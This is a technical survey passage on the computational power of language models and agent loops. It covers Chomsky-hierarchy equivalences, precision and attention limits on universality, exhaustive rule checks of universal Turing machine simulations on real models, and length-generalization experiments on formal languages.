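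The appending system can recognize x#x. It can put each token it reads back at the end of the string, so no letter of x is lost. It can then go through the string repeatedly, marking off one pair of matching letters at a time. In general, it recognizes exactly the languages that deterministic linear bounded automata do. Kuroda asked whether these are all the type-1 languages, and the question is still open.

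As with Lag systems, the limit disappears if the manager may add two tokens before it deletes one. The model can still produce one token at a time, because the manager runs it twice on the same pair, once with the marker ⟨1⟩ in front and once with ⟨2⟩. The manager then appends both results and deletes the first token of the string. This requires a window of three tokens, and the resulting systems can simulate every Turing machine.

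### Sub-tasks and external memory

Many agents (programs that run a language model repeatedly to carry out a task) fit neither of these patterns. An agent may open a sub-task with its own context, finish it and return only a short result to the main task. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a system of this kind. The model reads only the active context, while the system keeps the unfinished ones in external storage and restores each one when its sub-task ends.

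*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that such an agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton if each task has a bounded context and a bounded number of sub-tasks. The agent always returns to the most recent unfinished task, so the unfinished tasks form a stack. If the agent can also create several sub-tasks and explore them as alternatives, it is equivalent to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton.

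The stack lets the agent recognize palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abb#bba. The agent reads a and opens a sub-task, which reads b and opens another, which reads b and opens a third. At the marker, the third sub-task ends. The agent returns to the second b and compares it with the next letter of the input, then does the same with the first b and with a. Like any pushdown automaton, such an agent can't recognize strings of the form x#x, where the same string x appears on both sides of the marker.

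According to Viriyasuthee, an agent that can also look up its earlier results is again universal, but only if the labels of the stored results come from an infinite set. If the model has to write the whole label itself, a fixed window allows only finitely many labels. With addresses of at most 20 digits, for example, it can reach at most 10²⁰ blocks of memory. In Viriyasuthee's construction, the memory system computes each new label from the label of the current task, so the model only has to indicate where to go next. Similarly, a Turing machine doesn't need addresses because its head only moves to a neighbouring square.

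Without lookup, an agent also takes more time. Suppose that each of 30 tasks needs the results of the two before it, as in computing the Fibonacci numbers. An agent with only a stack has to solve the same sub-tasks repeatedly, which takes about 2.7 million calls, while an agent with lookup solves each task once.

Other proofs store the tape directly. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) divides it into fixed-size blocks, each with an address, and the agent loads the blocks it needs into the window. The paper presents its theorem as a more explicit version of earlier results about models with external memory.

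The table compares these systems with the Chomsky hierarchy. The third column gives the power of the best possible model with each manager, so a particular trained model may be able to do much less.

| Context manager | What can grow | Equivalent machine | Chomsky type | Recognizes x#x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | nothing | finite automaton | 3 | no |
| Opens nested sub-tasks with bounded contexts | the stack of unfinished tasks | pushdown automaton | 2 | no |
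| Reads at the front, adds one token | nothing, but it keeps a string as long as the input | deterministic linear bounded automaton | 1, or slightly less | yes |
| Reads at the front, adds up to two tokens | the string | Turing machine | 0 | yes |
| Reads and writes external memory | the memory | Turing machine | 0 | yes |

The match arises because every machine in the hierarchy has a finite-state controller and the machines differ only in how flexible their memory is, as *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) points out. A model with a fixed window and fixed precision is such a controller, and the context manager determines what kind of memory it has.

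### A model that reads the whole text

The formulas for attention work for any number of tokens, so in principle one can run a trained model with an unlimited window without changing its weights. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, study such a model, which reads the whole input and its own chain of thought at every step. They prove that it is not universal with either finite or infinite precision, though its limits differ in the two cases.

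With finite precision, the cause is that the position codes repeat. Many current models use rotary codes, which rotate parts of the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the distance between two tokens. Each angle increases by a fixed amount per token and starts again after a full circle. If the model keeps two decimal places, a full circle, 2π, becomes 6.28, and every angle is a multiple of 0.01. Each angle then has only 628 possible values, so it must repeat after at most 628 tokens. A token 10 places back gets the same code as one 638 places back.

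Adding 628 more copies of "+ 1" to the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 creates tokens with the same content and position codes as thousands of earlier ones. The proof considers each attention head separately. If the head gives such tokens a weight that rounds to zero, the extra copies have no effect. If it gives them a positive weight, there are so many of them that the denominator of the softmax overflows. In the arithmetic that Qiao and colleagues assume, dividing by an overflowed number gives zero, so the head returns zero with or without the extra copies.

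In both cases the model computes the same vectors for both sums, so it writes the same first token. The same argument applies after each new token, so the chains of thought and the answers are identical. The two sums have different values, so the model gets at least one of them wrong. The theorem covers every function that gives a different output for each number of repetitions of some block in its input, including arithmetic.

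The proof guarantees the failure only at very large lengths, starting at about 12.6 million copies for a model with two layers and two decimal places. With three decimal places, the threshold is more than 6 billion copies for each layer. The proof also assumes a treatment of overflow that differs in detail from the arithmetic of real processors. It doesn't contradict Li and Wang's universal transformers with constant precision, because those drop old tokens from a window whose length matches the tape.

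### How much one token can matter

With unlimited precision the position codes need not repeat, but another problem remains. Attention spreads its weight over the whole text. If all the attention scores lie between −S and S, no single token among n can receive more than e²ˢ/n of the weight. Qiao and colleagues use this to bound how far the scores for the next token can move if one earlier token changes:

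change ≤ C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

Here L is the number of layers, and C depends on the model but not on the text. With one layer, the effect of the changed token shrinks like 1/n. A second layer also takes input from all the other positions that the changed token has slightly altered. Those effects add up to about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like ln n, so each further layer contributes another factor of ln n.

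The bound can't be improved in general. In a two-layer model whose heads always give equal weight to every token up to the current one, changing the first token affects the last position by 0.0095 times the original change in a text of a thousand tokens, and by 0.000016 times in a text of a million.

For three layers and C = 1, the bound is 0.048 at a thousand tokens and 0.00019 at a million. What this means for an answer depends on its margin, which is the difference between the scores of the chosen token and the runner-up. Take two expressions that differ in a single symbol:

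- ((0 + 0) + 1) = 1
- ((0 + 0) × 1) = 0

Adding zeros inside the brackets can make both texts arbitrarily long. The model's outputs for the two must differ at some point, and up to that point the texts differ in only one token. At a million tokens, the two margins at that point add up to at most 0.00038, so a chatbot that samples tokens according to their probabilities would choose between the right token and the wrong one at odds of about 50.01 to 49.99.

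So no model of this kind can keep a fixed margin, however small, on inputs of every length. The theorem holds for any function that has infinitely many inputs where changing a few tokens changes the result. The number of changed tokens may grow with the input length n, as long as it grows no faster than n raised to some power below 1.

With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding needs no margin, because it picks the highest-scoring token however small its lead. Qiao and colleagues prove that training in this case has zero probability of producing a model that is right at every length. They assume that the trained weights are random, that no exact value has positive probability, and that only a limited number of different chains of thought count as correct (just one for arithmetic with a fixed order of operations). The model can then answer two nearly identical long inputs correctly only if the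 difference between two numbers in its output layer falls in a very narrow interval. The interval shrinks as inputs get longer, so at most one value works at every length, and the difference has zero probability of equaling it. Because the theorem requires correctness at every length, a model that is right on every expression anyone will ever write could still count as a failure.

These results have several limits:

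- The bound is weak for deep models. With 32 layers, (ln n)³¹/n keeps rising until the text has 29 trillion tokens, and it doesn't fall below 1 until about 10⁶⁸. C can also be huge, because it contains factors such as e²ˢ. The theorem therefore doesn't explain errors that current models make on texts of ordinary length.
- Qiao and colleagues state that the bound doesn't carry over to finite precision. Rounding can turn a tiny difference into one of at least the last decimal place, and further layers can amplify it. There are also only finitely many sets of weights with finite precision, so a correct one, if it exists, can have a positive probability.
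- Their model has no layer normalization. Exact normalization can blow up an arbitrarily small difference, which is how Chiang and Cholak made their parity model as confident as they liked. Practical versions add a small constant before dividing, which limits the magnification, so a similar bound should hold for them with a much larger C.
- The attention scores must stay within a fixed range. In the universal softmax transformers of Jiang and colleagues, the scores grow with ln n, which can make up for the division by n.

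Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is universal if one drops the extra assumptions.

### An agent that searches and replaces

The same paper proves that an agent built from finite-precision transformers is universal. The agent has a memory, one transformer that decides whether to continue, and another that carries out a single step. It also has a few simple tools that find a marked place in the memory, replace the text there, check whether to stop, and clean up the output.

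The memory holds the current configuration of a Turing machine, with the state written just before the symbol under the head. For the adding machine of the first section, two cycles look like this:

| Memory | Segment the search tool finds | Replacement the model writes | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 q2 1 0 1 1 | 0 q2 1 | 0 1 q2 | 0 1 q2 0 1 1 |
| 0 1 q2 0 1 1 | 1 q2 0 | 1 1 q3 | 0 1 1 q3 1 1 |

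Each cycle applies one rule of a type-0 grammar that follows the machine's moves. The model's weights store these rules in place of a written list. A machine that takes t steps needs at most t + 1 decisions, and the memory grows in proportion to the input length plus t. The precision depends only on the number of the machine's states. One transformer can perform both roles if a special token in its prompt marks which one to perform.

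The agent avoids the earlier limits because the model that carries out the steps reads only a short segment. The deciding transformer reads the whole memory, so strictly speaking it has no fixed window. But it only checks for the halting state, which it could also find in the short segment.

### Every computer is finite

A laptop with n bits of memory and storage has at most 2ⁿ states, so it is a finite automaton too. One objection is that people still call computers universal, so being a finite automaton shouldn't count against language models either.

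Noosphere89 (2025), in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, quotes Akhlaghpour's answer from another post that "unbounded" memory means the machine's description sets no limit on it, even if physics may. A program that counts to a thousand on a small computer will count to a trillion on a larger one without any change, whereas a finite automaton that counts to a thousand needs a new table to count further. In the comments, jbash replies that no device anyone can build meets the definition, since even its address wires limit its memory. Noosphere89 came to see the dispute as mostly about definitions, which seems right. The useful test is whether the same program can do more with more memory.

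A language model's program is its weights, but there are three places to add memory. One is the window. Akhlaghpour first argued that a transformer is a finite automaton because its window is fixed, but later withdrew the argument because the design of a transformer sets no maximum. That holds for transformers with rotary position codes, which work at any distance. Models such as BERT instead learned a separate vector for each position, so a longer window requires new weights. Even with rotary codes, each token added to the window takes some attention away from the others, unlike space added to a disk. Qiao and colleagues prove that the same weights eventually stop working for some problems.

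Akhlaghpour compares using more digits of precision to buying more memory. The comparison is fair for a construction like that of Qiu and colleagues, because its weights already specify what to do with the extra digits. But there is no reason to expect a trained model to behave well with digits that its training never used.

The third place is outside the model, in the string or files that the context manager keeps. A system that adds two tokens per step, or one with external memory, can handle longer computations if it gets a larger disk, with the same weights, window and precision. A summarizing system gains nothing from a larger disk, because it never keeps more than one window of text. So context managers still differ, despite the finite-computer objection.

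### A model that always stops

Logrus Global's *Why no AGI can be built with language models*, a company blog post, argues that a language model stops with probability one, whereas a Turing machine must be able to run forever. It concludes that language models are not Turing-complete and cannot reason in general.

The premise holds for many models that pick tokens at random. If the end token always has a probability of at least 0.1 per cent, the chance of writing more than 10,000 tokens is less than 1 in 20,000, and the chance of writing forever is zero. But under greedy decoding, the end token never appears if it is never the most probable token. The universality proofs use deterministic decoding, and their models run forever when the machine they simulate does. A context manager can also ignore the end token and ask for more text.

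Services also limit the number of tokens. A system that always stops within a fixed limit isn't universal, because a universal system must be able to run as long as the machine it simulates. The same is true of any program that an operator stops after an hour. As with memory, it matters whether a higher limit helps without changing the model. If a correct simulation reaches an answer after 50,000 tokens, a limit of 10,000 cuts it off and a limit of 100,000 doesn't. Someone who keeps raising the limit will eventually get every answer that the simulated machine would give. Reaching the limit only shows that the machine hasn't halted yet, so it must not count as a "no".

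### Context managers that run programs

Many deployed assistants can write a Python program and have the system run it. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can call a universal tool, the whole system can be universal whatever the transformer does. To rule this out, they limit their managers to a queue of tokens, a constant amount of other memory and a few fixed operations, such as removing tokens from the front of the queue and adding them at the end.

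Replacing the model with one that always writes the same token shows the difference. A manager that runs programs from the input is still universal, but a queue manager can only shift tokens and add copies of that one token. The agent of Qiao and colleagues is similarly limited, since its tools find and replace text but contain no transition table. In the last two systems, the model has to supply a complete and correct table, a finite requirement that one can check rule by rule.

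## Checking every rule of a universal system on real models

The agent at the end of the previous section works only if its model applies a finite table without mistakes. Three studies between 2023 and 2026, all co-authored by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans, tested existing models for this ability. Each used the same small universal Turing machine, listed every situation that can arise while the machine runs, and checked the model's answer in each one.

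### Why a finite check is enough

Suppose a model runs in the extended decoding loop described earlier, and each prompt contains the rules of a universal Lag system followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each prompt depends only on the current pair. The 2026 table has 1,857 rules, so at most 1,857 different prompts can occur before the machine halts, however long it runs.

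The string is correct at the start. If it is correct before a call and the model gives the reply that the table prescribes, it is also correct after the call. By induction, it stays correct for as long as the model gives the prescribed replies. Similarly, someone who knows the products of single digits and follows the procedure for long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length.

Most tests of language models use a sample of questions and estimate how the model would do on the rest. This test covers every rule of the system, so there is nothing left to estimate. Researchers may therefore adjust the prompt until every rule passes, which would be cheating on an ordinary test.

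### A model with an external memory

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) tested Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A short Python program keeps a memory with one entry for each used square of the Turing machine's tape, one for the position of the head and one for the next prompt. Each of the machine's 15 states has its own prompt. In every cycle, the program inserts the symbol under the head into the current prompt, sends the prompt to the model and carries out the instructions in the reply.

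When state A reads a 0, for example, the prompt sets the result to "write 0, move right, go to B". It then adds that if 0 equals 1, the result is "write 1, move right, go to A" instead. The real prompts express this in a terse code. The model has to reply with the final result. The prompts leave out the number of the square, which the program fills in afterwards, so they stay the same however long the tape gets. The machine's 30 table entries need only 29 prompts, since state F does the same thing on either symbol. With greedy decoding, the model answered all 29 correctly.

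The model only decides whether a digit is 1 and copies one of two strings. Each prompt also opens with 13 worked examples, which are 13 of the 29 test cases with their answers. The Python program stores the tape, fetches the right square and updates a head position that can grow without limit. Schuurmans restricted the program to simple text matching and addition so that it would not be universal by itself, but in a later paper he and two colleagues concede that the external parsers weaken the result.

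Even so, the prompts took effort. Some other large models failed, and the instructions apparently had to be very compact. Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if … then … else" instructions, so using a universal machine with only six states was impractical.

### One prompt for the whole table

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the parsers by making the model act as a Lag system. They gave each of the table's 262 three-part symbols a two-token code, because writing the symbols out with brackets and commas would waste tokens.

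The prompt consists of copies of the entire table in this code, followed by four tokens for the two symbols at the front of the string. The model must reply with two tokens, or with four for the 16 rules that lengthen the string, and then stop. Most rules take six tokens, so one copy of the table needs at least 12,000 tokens. After some experimentation with the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro replied correctly for all 2,027 rules.

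Google has since retired that model, so nobody else can repeat the test. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore turned to a version of Llama 4, whose weights Meta has released, and to the smaller table of 1,857 rules. They again used two-token codes, and they automated the search for a prompt. The search started from a plain-language description of the task, tested prompts, and used the rules the model got wrong as feedback for the next attempt.

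A prompt passes only if the model, under greedy decoding, produces exactly the code of the right output followed by the halt token for every rule. No two symbols may share a code. The final prompt passed on all 1,857 rules.

### Networks without training

The 2024 paper conjectures that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. Lewandowski and colleagues tested a version of this conjecture on small networks with fixed random weights.

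An untrained network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained a codebook instead. An encoder turns each symbol into a vector. The random network reads the vectors of the two front symbols and produces another vector, which is rounded to the nearest codebook entry. A decoder turns that entry back into a symbol. Training changed only the encoder and the decoder. Each update used all 1,857 rules, and training stopped after at most 20,000 updates.

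They tried three architectures:

- an attention network with eight heads
- a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps an internal state
- a "meta network", which adjusts its own weights by small gradient steps while it reads, and starts afresh on each input

The length of the vectors sets the size of each network. Each architecture has a minimum length for success, which is shorter for some than for others. With vectors of 64 numbers, all three architectures succeeded from each of 30 random starting points, and the fastest runs needed only about 1,000 updates. Thirty successes in thirty attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 90 per cent, and these networks are tiny compared with real language models, so the conjecture remains open for larger ones.

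The rules can enter the system only through the encoder and decoder, because nothing else changes. The codebook has plenty of room for them, since the outputs of all the rules amount to about 15,000 bits and its 249 vectors of 64 numbers contain almost 16,000 numbers. But the encoder gives each symbol its vector separately, and the right output depends on the pair of symbols, so the random network must combine them.

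In an ordinary language model, the token vectors are part of the weights, so one could describe the experiment as training the outer layers of a network and leaving the middle random. In the experiment's favour, the fitting happens only once. Because the table is universal, a new program needs a new input string but no new codebook.

### What the model and the loop contribute

The prompts for Gemini and Llama already contain every answer, so the model only has to match four tokens against a list and copy what comes next. Only 1,857 different prompts ever occur, so a table of stored replies could replace the model without changing the simulation. The 4-gram table from an earlier section is also universal when run in the same loop. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that a model can look up a row exactly in a list of about two thousand, but weak evidence of any other ability.

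The loop supplies the memory but, like the queue managers of the previous section, it is universal only if the model supplies a correct table. The checks do not cover the harder task of standard decoding, which chatbots normally use and in which the model itself would have to keep track of where the front of the string is.

Cui and colleagues point out that the 2023 study gives no constructive proof of how a transformer carries out the operations. An exhaustive check doesn't need such a proof, but without one the result holds only for the exact model and prompt tested, so a new version of the model requires a new check.

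### Exact decoding on real hardware

The induction assumes that the same prompt always produces the same reply. All three studies set the temperature, which controls the randomness of decoding, to zero, and the two later ones also fixed the random seeds. These settings don't guarantee identical replies on an ordinary server.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

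The cause is that a computer rounds after each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them. Servers process several requests together, and the number of requests, which depends on how many other people are using the server, affects the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output, even with greedy decoding.

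Engineers can remove the problem, but doing so slows the model down. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later version.

A rule passes if the right token is the most probable, even by a margin so small that rounding could reverse it. Two good ways to continue a sentence about Feynman's birthplace may be almost equally probable. Looking up a row in a list should usually give one token a clearer lead, so rounding may seldom matter here, but a proof about unlimited runs requires that it never matter. Because Llama 4's weights are public, one can run the model with deterministic routines and repeat the check on exactly that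 setup.

### Error rates over a million calls

Suppose that decoding is not exact, and that each reply is wrong with a small probability e, independently of the others. A run of T calls is then free of errors with probability

(1 − e)^T ≈ exp(−eT)

For a million calls, this gives:

| Chance of a run without errors | Largest allowed error rate per call |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 in 1.4 million |
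| 90 per cent | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 99 per cent | 1 in 100 million |

If a model makes an error on 1 call in 1,000, which would be excellent on most tests, its chance of completing a million calls without an error is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A million calls is not a long run for these systems, since the universal machine needs 980,400 calls to take one step to the right on a ring of 100 symbols. At 11,000 tokens or more per prompt, the model would read about 11 billion tokens for that step.

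One call per rule is enough if decoding is exact, but otherwise the published checks would establish very little about such runs. A model that passes one trial of each of the 1,857 rules could still have an average error rate as high as 1 in 620, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million calls without a mistake, or some 160,000 for each rule.

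The average over the rules can also mislead, because a run uses some rules far more often than others. On a ring of 100 symbols, more than 90% of calls move an unmarked symbol to the back when its neighbour is also unmarked. At most nine rules cover those cases, so their reliability matters far more than a typical rule's.

Repeated calls can make up for occasional mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system completed a run of this length without an error. It used separate calls for each move, discarded replies whose form suggested a mistake, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p and there is only one possible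 wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If 1 reply in 100 is wrong, accepting an answer once it leads by three votes leaves about one error per million moves. Requiring a lead of four leaves one per 96 million, which makes a perfect run of a million moves about 99 per cent likely and takes little more than four calls per move. Each vote added to the required lead allows a run 99 times as long with the same reliability.

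Voting doesn't help with a rule that the model usually gets wrong. For any fixed lead, some chance of error remains at every step, so a long enough run will fail. Voting can therefore support a run of any length chosen in advance, but not the unlimited runs that universality requires.

### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from their experiments that training can't be the source of a language model's computational power, because untrained networks are already universal. They say training instead improves "programmability", meaning how easily people can direct the model. An untrained network needs a specially fitted codebook, whereas a trained one accepts instructions in English. Further training leaves users with less work to do in finding a good prompt. They also argue that a model's failures at planning or logic are in principle failures of prompting, because some prompt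 exists for every computable behaviour.

The checks refute the claim that no loop around a model such as Llama 4 could compute everything an ordinary computer can. But to write the prompt that the theorem guarantees for a planning problem, somebody must first write a planning program and translate it into the notation of the 15-state machine. The loop then runs that program while the model looks up rows in the table, so the program does the planning. We learn little about the model from this, just as we learn little about a laptop that can't translate French from the fact that it only lacks the right program.

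Cui and colleagues argue that universality concerns whether a function is computable under some encoding, and that it doesn't settle whether a model can "acquire, generalize, or robustly use the relevant solution".

Finding the right prompt is a separate problem, and universality makes it harder. Rice's theorem applies to any universal system, so no algorithm can determine, for every prompt, whether that prompt makes the system compute a given function. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability and the amount of computation required limit what people can get from a model, and that the necessary prompt may be long and have little structure. In the talk *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) said that efforts to make models more directable through post-training face "severe computational limits". Even getting exact lookups from a table took experimentation or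 an automated search in the three studies.

There is also a limit on how short prompts can be. A yes-or-no function on 20-bit strings gives an answer for each of 1,048,576 strings, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 63,000 tokens carries only about 1,046,000 bits, so most of these functions need a longer prompt, whatever the model's weights are. Most of them are random tables with no practical use, but the same reasoning applies to useful information such as the contents of a dictionary, which must be in either the weights or the prompt.

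Training determines which functions a short prompt can make a model compute. As Lewandowski and colleagues argue, this is only a matter of convenience when the model runs in a loop with unlimited text and time. It matters far more to someone who asks a short question and can wait only a minute, because no short English prompt will make an untrained network add two numbers.

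## Experiments that train networks on formal languages

The universality proofs specify a transformer's weights so that it simulates a machine. A real model gets its weights from training, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until the model's predictions fit a finite set of examples. Weights that simulate a Turing machine may therefore exist even if training never produces them. To find out what training does produce, researchers train small networks on formal languages, where a short program can generate any number of examples and check every answer.

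### Suitable weights and learned weights

A finite set of examples never determines a rule. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can be continued in infinitely many ways, and a network that is right on every string of up to 40 symbols could do anything on longer ones. What it does there depends on its inductive bias, the preference for some rules over others that comes from its architecture, starting weights and training method. Experiments test this bias by measuring length generalization, which is accuracy on strings longer than those in training. A network that relies on a shortcut can score well on new strings of a familiar length but usually fails on much longer ones, whereas a network that has learned the algorithm behind the examples succeeds on both.

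A learner that prefers automata with few states doesn't need very long examples. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, show that strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough for it to identify a finite automaton with n states, because any two automata of that size that accept different languages disagree on at least one such string. Parity takes two states, so strings of up to two symbols suffice. Tracking five cups takes 120 states, so it needs strings of up to 238 symbols.

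Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, studied how many examples a transformer needs to learn what a Turing machine computes. They constructed a family of transformers that can simulate Turing machines with k states that halt within T steps. They proved that if a random sample of inputs and answers is large enough, the transformer in this family that best fits it will almost certainly be wrong on at most a small fraction of new inputs. The required sample size grows only polynomially with k, log T and the number of tape symbols. For a machine that runs for a billion steps, log₂ T is about 30.

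Earlier constructions would need a sample at least proportional to T because they depend on numbers as small as 1/T, which a tiny error in the weights can spoil. Wei and colleagues instead wrote positions in binary and added layers that round every intermediate result. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through 100 layers that each multiply it by a weight of 1, and training leaves every weight 3 per cent too low. The output falls to about 0.05. If a rounding step after each layer turns anything above 2/3 into 1, the output stays at 1.

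The theorem covers new inputs from the same source as the training examples, so it does not guarantee anything about longer ones. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, although the measure of fit in the proof is too hard to optimize in practice. Experiments therefore have to test how networks handle longer inputs and how well practical training methods work.

### Fifteen tasks across the hierarchy

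DeepMind's 2022 paper *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* tested length generalization by training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The models trained on newly generated strings of 1 to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score was the percentage of output symbols that the model got right. The paper reports the best of ten random starts for each task and counts 90 per cent or more as success. Guessing gives 50 per cent on most tasks and 20 per cent on four.

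They compared five architectures: a plain recurrent network (RNN), whose only memory is its internal state; an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with extra memory cells that can act as counters; an RNN with a stack; an RNN with a tape; and a transformer. The table shows how many tasks each one solved. A task is "deterministic context-free" if a pushdown automaton without choices can solve it.

| Architecture | Regular (4 tasks) | Deterministic context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
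|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| RNN with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| RNN with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks' abilities match those of the machines in the Chomsky hierarchy quite well. But the network with a tape failed on binary multiplication and square roots, perhaps because these tasks need more than the one step per symbol that the network performs. In the RNN that solved parity, the internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the latest symbol. The network with a stack solved arithmetic with brackets by storing its intermediate result whenever a bracket opened and retrieving it when the bracket closed.

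Transformers don't fit the pattern. They could sort symbols, which is a context-sensitive task, and tell whether the first and last symbols of a string were equal. But on three regular tasks, the best transformer scored 52 per cent for parity, 62 per cent for following moves around a ring of five positions, and 24 per cent for simple arithmetic modulo 5, where guessing gives 20.

The researchers blamed the position encodings. A transformer needs them to represent the order of the symbols, and a longer string contains positions that did not occur in training. When they trained a transformer to reverse strings, its first-layer activations for 50 symbols looked like those for 40, but those for 150 were completely different. They tried five ways of handling positions, including leaving out the encodings, and got similar failures.

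This can't be the whole explanation for parity, where the order of the symbols doesn't matter. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer from an earlier section computes parity at every length, using position vectors chosen for the purpose. So a softmax transformer can represent the solution, but the transformers trained on short strings did not learn it. More training data didn't help the failing architectures either, even when they could fit the training strings perfectly.

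### Accepting and rejecting strings

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages, and the matching machines accept or reject strings. In the DeepMind tasks, networks instead had to produce an output string, because it is hard to generate a good set of strings outside a language. This changes the meaning of the levels. For example, the set of all strings of a's and b's is regular, but reversing each string requires a stack.

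Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, corrected this mismatch with a benchmark named FLaRe. It has 18 languages, of which seven are regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. Each training set has 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, about half of them in the language. The others are either random strings or members of the language with a few symbols changed. The edited strings force the network to look beyond superficial features. The test strings had up to 500 symbols, and the networks had five layers and about 64,000 weights.

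The benchmark also separates an architecture's inductive bias from the best performance it can reach, which earlier experiments had mixed up. To measure inductive bias, one set of runs used strings no longer than the training strings to decide when to stop training. To measure the best performance, another set used strings of up to 80 symbols, which gave the training procedure a hint about longer inputs, and the researchers reported the best of 40 runs.

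The best runs were perfect only on regular languages and on Majority, the strings of 0s and 1s with more 1s than 0s. The RNN was perfect on six of the seven regular languages, and the transformer on only two. The transformer's best run on parity scored 60 per cent. Larger networks mostly did no better.

Some of the DeepMind results changed under the new design. Every recurrent architecture had solved the task of following moves around a ring, but in FLaRe no architecture scored above 93 per cent. FLaRe includes the final position in the string, and the networks had trouble rejecting strings that had the right form but the wrong final digit. High scores can therefore be misleading. The RNN and the LSTM scored 92 per cent on binary addition, but all their mistakes were well-formed sums with a wrong result.

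Neither experiment includes a language that is type 0 but not type 1. FLaRe needs a program that tests membership to label its strings, and no such program exists for an undecidable language. Some decidable languages also lie above type 1, but deciding them takes more than linear memory. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about the top of the hierarchy.

### Training on the steps of a computation

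In FLaRe and the main DeepMind experiments, the transformers had to answer without a chain of thought, so they were limited to what a single pass can compute. More recent experiments train transformers on the intermediate steps as well.

Jiang and colleagues, who proved that softmax transformers with a chain of thought are universal, trained transformers from scratch on five languages that need non-linear arithmetic: prime numbers, powers of two, divisibility, greatest common divisors and multiplication. The unary version writes each number as a row of letters, so the multiplication language contains strings of i a's, then j b's, then i × j c's. The binary version writes the numbers in 0s and 1s. They built a counter machine for each task and version. They trained the transformers on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 300. The table gives the range of accuracy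 over the five languages, in per cent.

| Version | 1–100 symbols | 101–200 symbols | 201–300 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no position encoding | 99.9–100 | 99.96–100 | 99.7–100 |
| Binary, relative positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Binary, no relative positions | 64.4–95 | 0.02–0.4 | 0 |

The pattern agrees with their theory, in which counting is enough for unary numbers but not for strings whose order matters. However, the numbers in the unary tasks are small, since a string of 300 letters can only express products below 300. The experiment supports the claim that relative positions matter, but it can't have tested the whole universal construction, because a binary input of 100 letters would need more than 10³⁰ filler tokens.

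Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, used a format that is closer to a Turing machine. A Turing program is a chain of thought that copies the whole tape at every step and makes a small edit. This is how Hou and colleagues write the sum of 4324 and 139, with the letters a to j in place of the digits 0 to 9 to mark the current column:

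| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the problem |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so carry 1 and write 3 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | only the 4 is left |
| 4463 | the answer |

The transformer had 150 million weights and a window of 500 tokens, and it dropped the oldest tokens when the window was full. Six of its 16 attention heads attended only to the last one to six tokens, and the other ten attended to the whole window without position encoding. This arrangement had already helped transformers copy strings longer than those in training.

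After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98 per cent accuracy. It also multiplied 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers with 97 per cent accuracy. When trained on 50-step sequences of arithmetic operations, it completed 80-step sequences with more than 97 per cent accuracy. Models with other position encodings did clearly worse.

Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 16,000 tokens in this format. If any error spoils the answer, 98 per cent accuracy means roughly one error in 800,000 tokens. That rate is impressive for a trained network, but by the arithmetic of the previous section it is still far too high for a computation of unlimited length. The context window also limits length, because adding two 250-digit numbers already fills it.

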